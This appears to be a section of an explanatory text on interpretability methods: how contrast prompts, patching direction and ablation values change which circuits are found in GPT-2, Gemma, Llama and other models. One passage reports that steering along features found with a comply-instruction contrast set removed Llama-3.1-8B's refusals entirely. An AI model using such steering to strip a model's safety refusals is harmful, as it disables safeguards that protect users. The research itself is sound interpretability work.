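The contrast prompt also sets the denominator of a head's normalized effect, which is the difference in $\mathrm{LD}$ between the task and contrast prompts. Suppose $\mathrm{LD}$ is 3.5 on the task prompt, and restoring a head raises $\mathrm{LD}$ by 0.7. If the contrast prompt makes the wrong answer correct, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{contrast}}$ is about −3.5 and the head's effect is $0.7/7=0.1$. If the contrast prompt favours neither answer, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{contrast}}$ is about 0 and the effect is $0.7/3.5=0.2$. A threshold of 0.15 would keep the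 head only in the second case.

When both prompts have the same answer, the denominator is close to zero and the effect means little. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, keeps only pairs with a denominator above 0.5. This avoids the problem but limits the search to pairs whose prompts the model clearly tells apart.

### Mary and John

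The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and over 100,000 such sentences the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Their proposed circuit has 26 heads, and three classes do most of the work:

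- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from John.
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it.

The circuit also includes induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, and negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

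One possible contrast prompt changes which name is repeated, and therefore which name is the answer, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The original and contrast prompts have the same two names in the same opening positions, and both repeat one of them. Patching can therefore reveal heads that carry information about which name is repeated or which name is the answer, but not a head that only detects that the sentence contains names.

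Another contrast prompt replaces the first two names with unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". This removes "Mary" from the text, so patching can reveal heads that carry the name itself.

Zhang and Nanda tried both contrasts on GPT-2 small, averaging across 500 sentences for each. They used the formula above and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

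| Class of head | Heads in these classes | Found by changing the repeated name | Found by using unrelated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One list contains seven heads and the other five, and they share three, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. Two random lists of these lengths would share 0.24 heads on average, so the searches find related heads. But changing only the contrast prompts was enough to add or remove the whole class of S-inhibition heads.

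The likely reason is that steering attention away from John helps only if "Mary" is in the text to copy. When the contrast prompt changes the repeated name, both names are in the text, and restoring the S-inhibition heads together gave an effect of 1.04, a full recovery. When the contrast prompt uses Alice and Bob, "Mary" isn't in the text, so restoring these heads can't make the name movers copy it. Restoring a name mover's own output can still favour "Mary" because that output was already computed from a prompt containing the name.

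The first search may have missed the two name movers partly because of the cut-off. Strong effects from S-inhibition heads increase the standard deviation, which raises the cut-off for every other head.

Heimersheim and Nanda list further contrasts for the same task. Using a new third name, as in "Mary and John … Alice", tests for heads that register whether any name is repeated. Swapping every name, as in "John and Mary … Mary", changes the answer to "John" but leaves it in first position, so this contrast does not pick out heads that track only the answer's position. They recommend small changes when exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes when testing a finished circuit.

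### Restoring a signal or breaking it

Wang and colleagues replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Carol", and still found the S-inhibition heads. They patched in the opposite direction, inserting signals from the contrast sentence into the task sentence, and checked whether the preference for "Mary" fell. They also restricted each patch to chosen routes through the model. In this way they first found the name movers, and then the heads that determine where the name movers attend.

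Heimersheim and Nanda use two cases to explain why the direction of patching matters. If the model needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone harms the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but breaking A alone does nothing. When the contrast prompt uses unrelated names, S-inhibition heads resemble the first case, since the model needs both the signal to avoid John and a text that contains "Mary". The contrast prompt therefore limits what patching can find, and the direction of patching affects how much of that is found.

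### Contrast prompts in later studies

Rai and colleagues use contrast prompts with three unrelated names for all six of their variants of the Mary-and-John task. This keeps the comparison between variants consistent, but different contrast prompts might change how much the variants' circuits differ.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) deliberately varies the contrast when searching for the circuit that ESM-3, a protein sequence model, uses to detect repeated segments. The contrasts include shuffled segments and substitutions based on BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. All of them recovered a shared core, but one BLOSUM version ranked the relevant components better and so gave a smaller circuit. Here the choice of contrast affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism identified.

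Some data already contains contrasting pairs, so no one has to write a contrast prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers. It pairs the answer people preferred with the one they rejected. The two answers can differ in accuracy, length and tone at once, and patching would then pick out components without separating those responsible for each difference.

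Researchers can also add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. In GPT-2 XL, noise made factual recall appear concentrated in feed-forward layers around layer 16, with a peak two to five times as high as with swapped words. On the Mary-and-John task, they found signs that noise disrupts the model more broadly. Name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the repeated name, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the preference. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, because the model then processes a normal sentence.

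### Keeping the target prompts and changing the contrast set

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tests how the contrast set affects a different kind of search, one for sparse autoencoder features behind a behaviour. The method then steers the model by adding a direction to its residual stream to reduce that behaviour. It doesn't move signals between runs, but it still depends on a comparison.

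It connects two features in successive layers among those studied if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are at least slightly aligned. Each connection $e$ then gets the score

$$S(e)=P(e\mid D_+)-P(e\mid D_-)$$

where $P$ is the share of prompts on which the connection appears, $D_+$ is the set of target prompts and $D_-$ is the contrast set. The method keeps up to 30 connections with the highest scores and averages the directions of their features in each layer.

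In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Saadatinia and colleagues changed the contrast set and kept the target prompts fixed, except in the last row of the table, where they randomly split the data again, which changed both sets. The table compares each result with the original search. Cosine similarity is between the steering directions, and the reduction is the fall in the average toxicity or sycophancy score, both measured as probabilities.

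| Contrast set | Toxic text: Jaccard, connections | Cosine | Reduction | Sycophancy: Jaccard, connections | Cosine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample, same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
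| Both sets redivided | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

For toxic text, using general web text as the contrast changed nearly all the connections found, but the steering directions remained fairly similar. Unrelated directions in a model of this size would have a cosine similarity close to zero. Steering still reduced toxicity, and the drop from 0.167 to 0.118 could be noise, since there were only about 50 toxic test prompts.

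The prompts for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view, were multiple-choice questions, a format that Wikipedia and web text don't have. With either as the contrast set, the search still returned some features but none of the original connections, and steering had no effect. The text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, was also exactly unchanged, which suggests that the best available setting was no steering.

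An invented example shows how a contrast set in the wrong format can do this.

| What the connection responds to | Share of sycophancy prompts | Share of matched questions | Score | Share of Wikipedia texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| A user's introduction | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

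When the contrast prompts are matched questions, the format appears in both sets and cancels out, so the connection for agreement ranks first. If Wikipedia text is used instead, the agreement connection still scores well, but dozens of connections for the format can score higher and fill all 30 places.

Toxicity results are less sensitive to the choice of contrast prompts because toxicity is present in the words of the prompt. Insults are rare in encyclopedia articles, ordinary web pages and polite comments, so connections that respond to insults score highly whichever of these is the contrast. Connections that respond to the style of the text may also enter the list, which would lower the Jaccard index. Averaging many feature directions makes the result less sensitive to which directions are included.

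Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result to the missing format, but this can't explain every result in the table. With a new contrast sample from the same source, the reduction also shrank to 0.014, below the 0.02 that they elsewhere require for a meaningful effect. Redividing both sets replaced most of the connections but preserved the reduction. Repeating the test with many matched contrast sets would show whether the 0.014 came from an unlucky sample or reflects a more general weakness.

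In their search for refusal features, Saadatinia and colleagues used the same harmful requests in both prompt sets, but added an instruction to the contrast set that makes the model comply. Features for the harmful subject therefore cancel out, which they wouldn't if the contrast set contained harmless requests. Steering with the resulting features reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 89% to zero. The researchers also read the features at the first word of the reply instead of the end of the prompt, so the contrast isn't the only possible reason for this result.

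### What replaces a removed signal

Ablation involves a similar choice, because something must replace the removed signal. Suppose a head outputs a constant 5 that later layers rely on, plus 1 when a name is repeated. On the Mary-and-John task, its output is always 6.

- The average over task sentences is 6, so replacing the signal with it changes nothing.
- The average over sentences with three unrelated names is 5, so replacing the signal removes only the information about the repeated name.
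- Replacing the signal with 0 removes that information and the constant as well.

Wang and colleagues used the average over sentences with unrelated names instead of zero ablation, because they had found the results of zero ablation noisy. They didn't average over the task's own sentences because that would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated. They averaged separately within each sentence template so that a verb's signal wouldn't mix with a noun's.

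*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that some other circuit studies replaced signals with averages, while others replaced them with signals from another prompt, and that the studies also altered different token positions. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues cite it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) as evidence that such choices can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

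Seth and colleagues' software, CircuitKIT, therefore tests each circuit in more than one way. Its patching test is the faithfulness test from the previous section, which replaces signals outside the circuit with those from the contrast prompts. The ablation test in this experiment set those signals to zero instead. Scores on either test can fall below 0 or above 1. The table shows circuits that EAP-IG found for the Mary-and-John task.

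| Model | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The patching scores are nearly equal, but the ablation scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. Seth and colleagues attribute this range to the replacement value. But every ablation score in the table uses zeros, so the range could also come from differences in how much zeros disrupt each model. The gap between the patching and ablation scores within one model is better evidence that the replacement value matters, because both scores test the same circuit. Repeating the ablation test with averages instead of zeros would show how much the scores depend on that choice. The circuits also keep about 70% of each model's components, so a high patching score isn't hard to reach.

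In GPT-2 small, three related discovery methods also produced circuits with the same patching score, 1.00, but different ablation scores of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22.

A circuit for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave an even larger gap. The contrast pairs matched harmful requests with harmless ones, and the measure was the model's preference for "No" over "Yes". When signals outside the circuit were replaced with those from the contrast prompts, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in this preference between harmful and harmless requests. When they were replaced with zeros, the score was −2.61, meaning that on harmful requests the remaining model preferred "Yes" even more than the full model did on harmless ones. A researcher could conclude from the first test that the circuit is mostly sufficient for refusal, and from the second that it can't refuse at all.

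The best replacement depends on what the researcher wants to know. Signals from a well-matched contrast prompt isolate one piece of information, while zeros are closer to the effect of deleting a component. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B using ten rankings. Accuracy after removal tended to be lower for rankings with higher patching scores (rank correlation −0.78), although the sign of this relationship varied between tasks. When they instead stored most weights at lower precision, accuracy across nine rankings correlated more strongly with the ablation score (0.73) than with the patching score (0.23).
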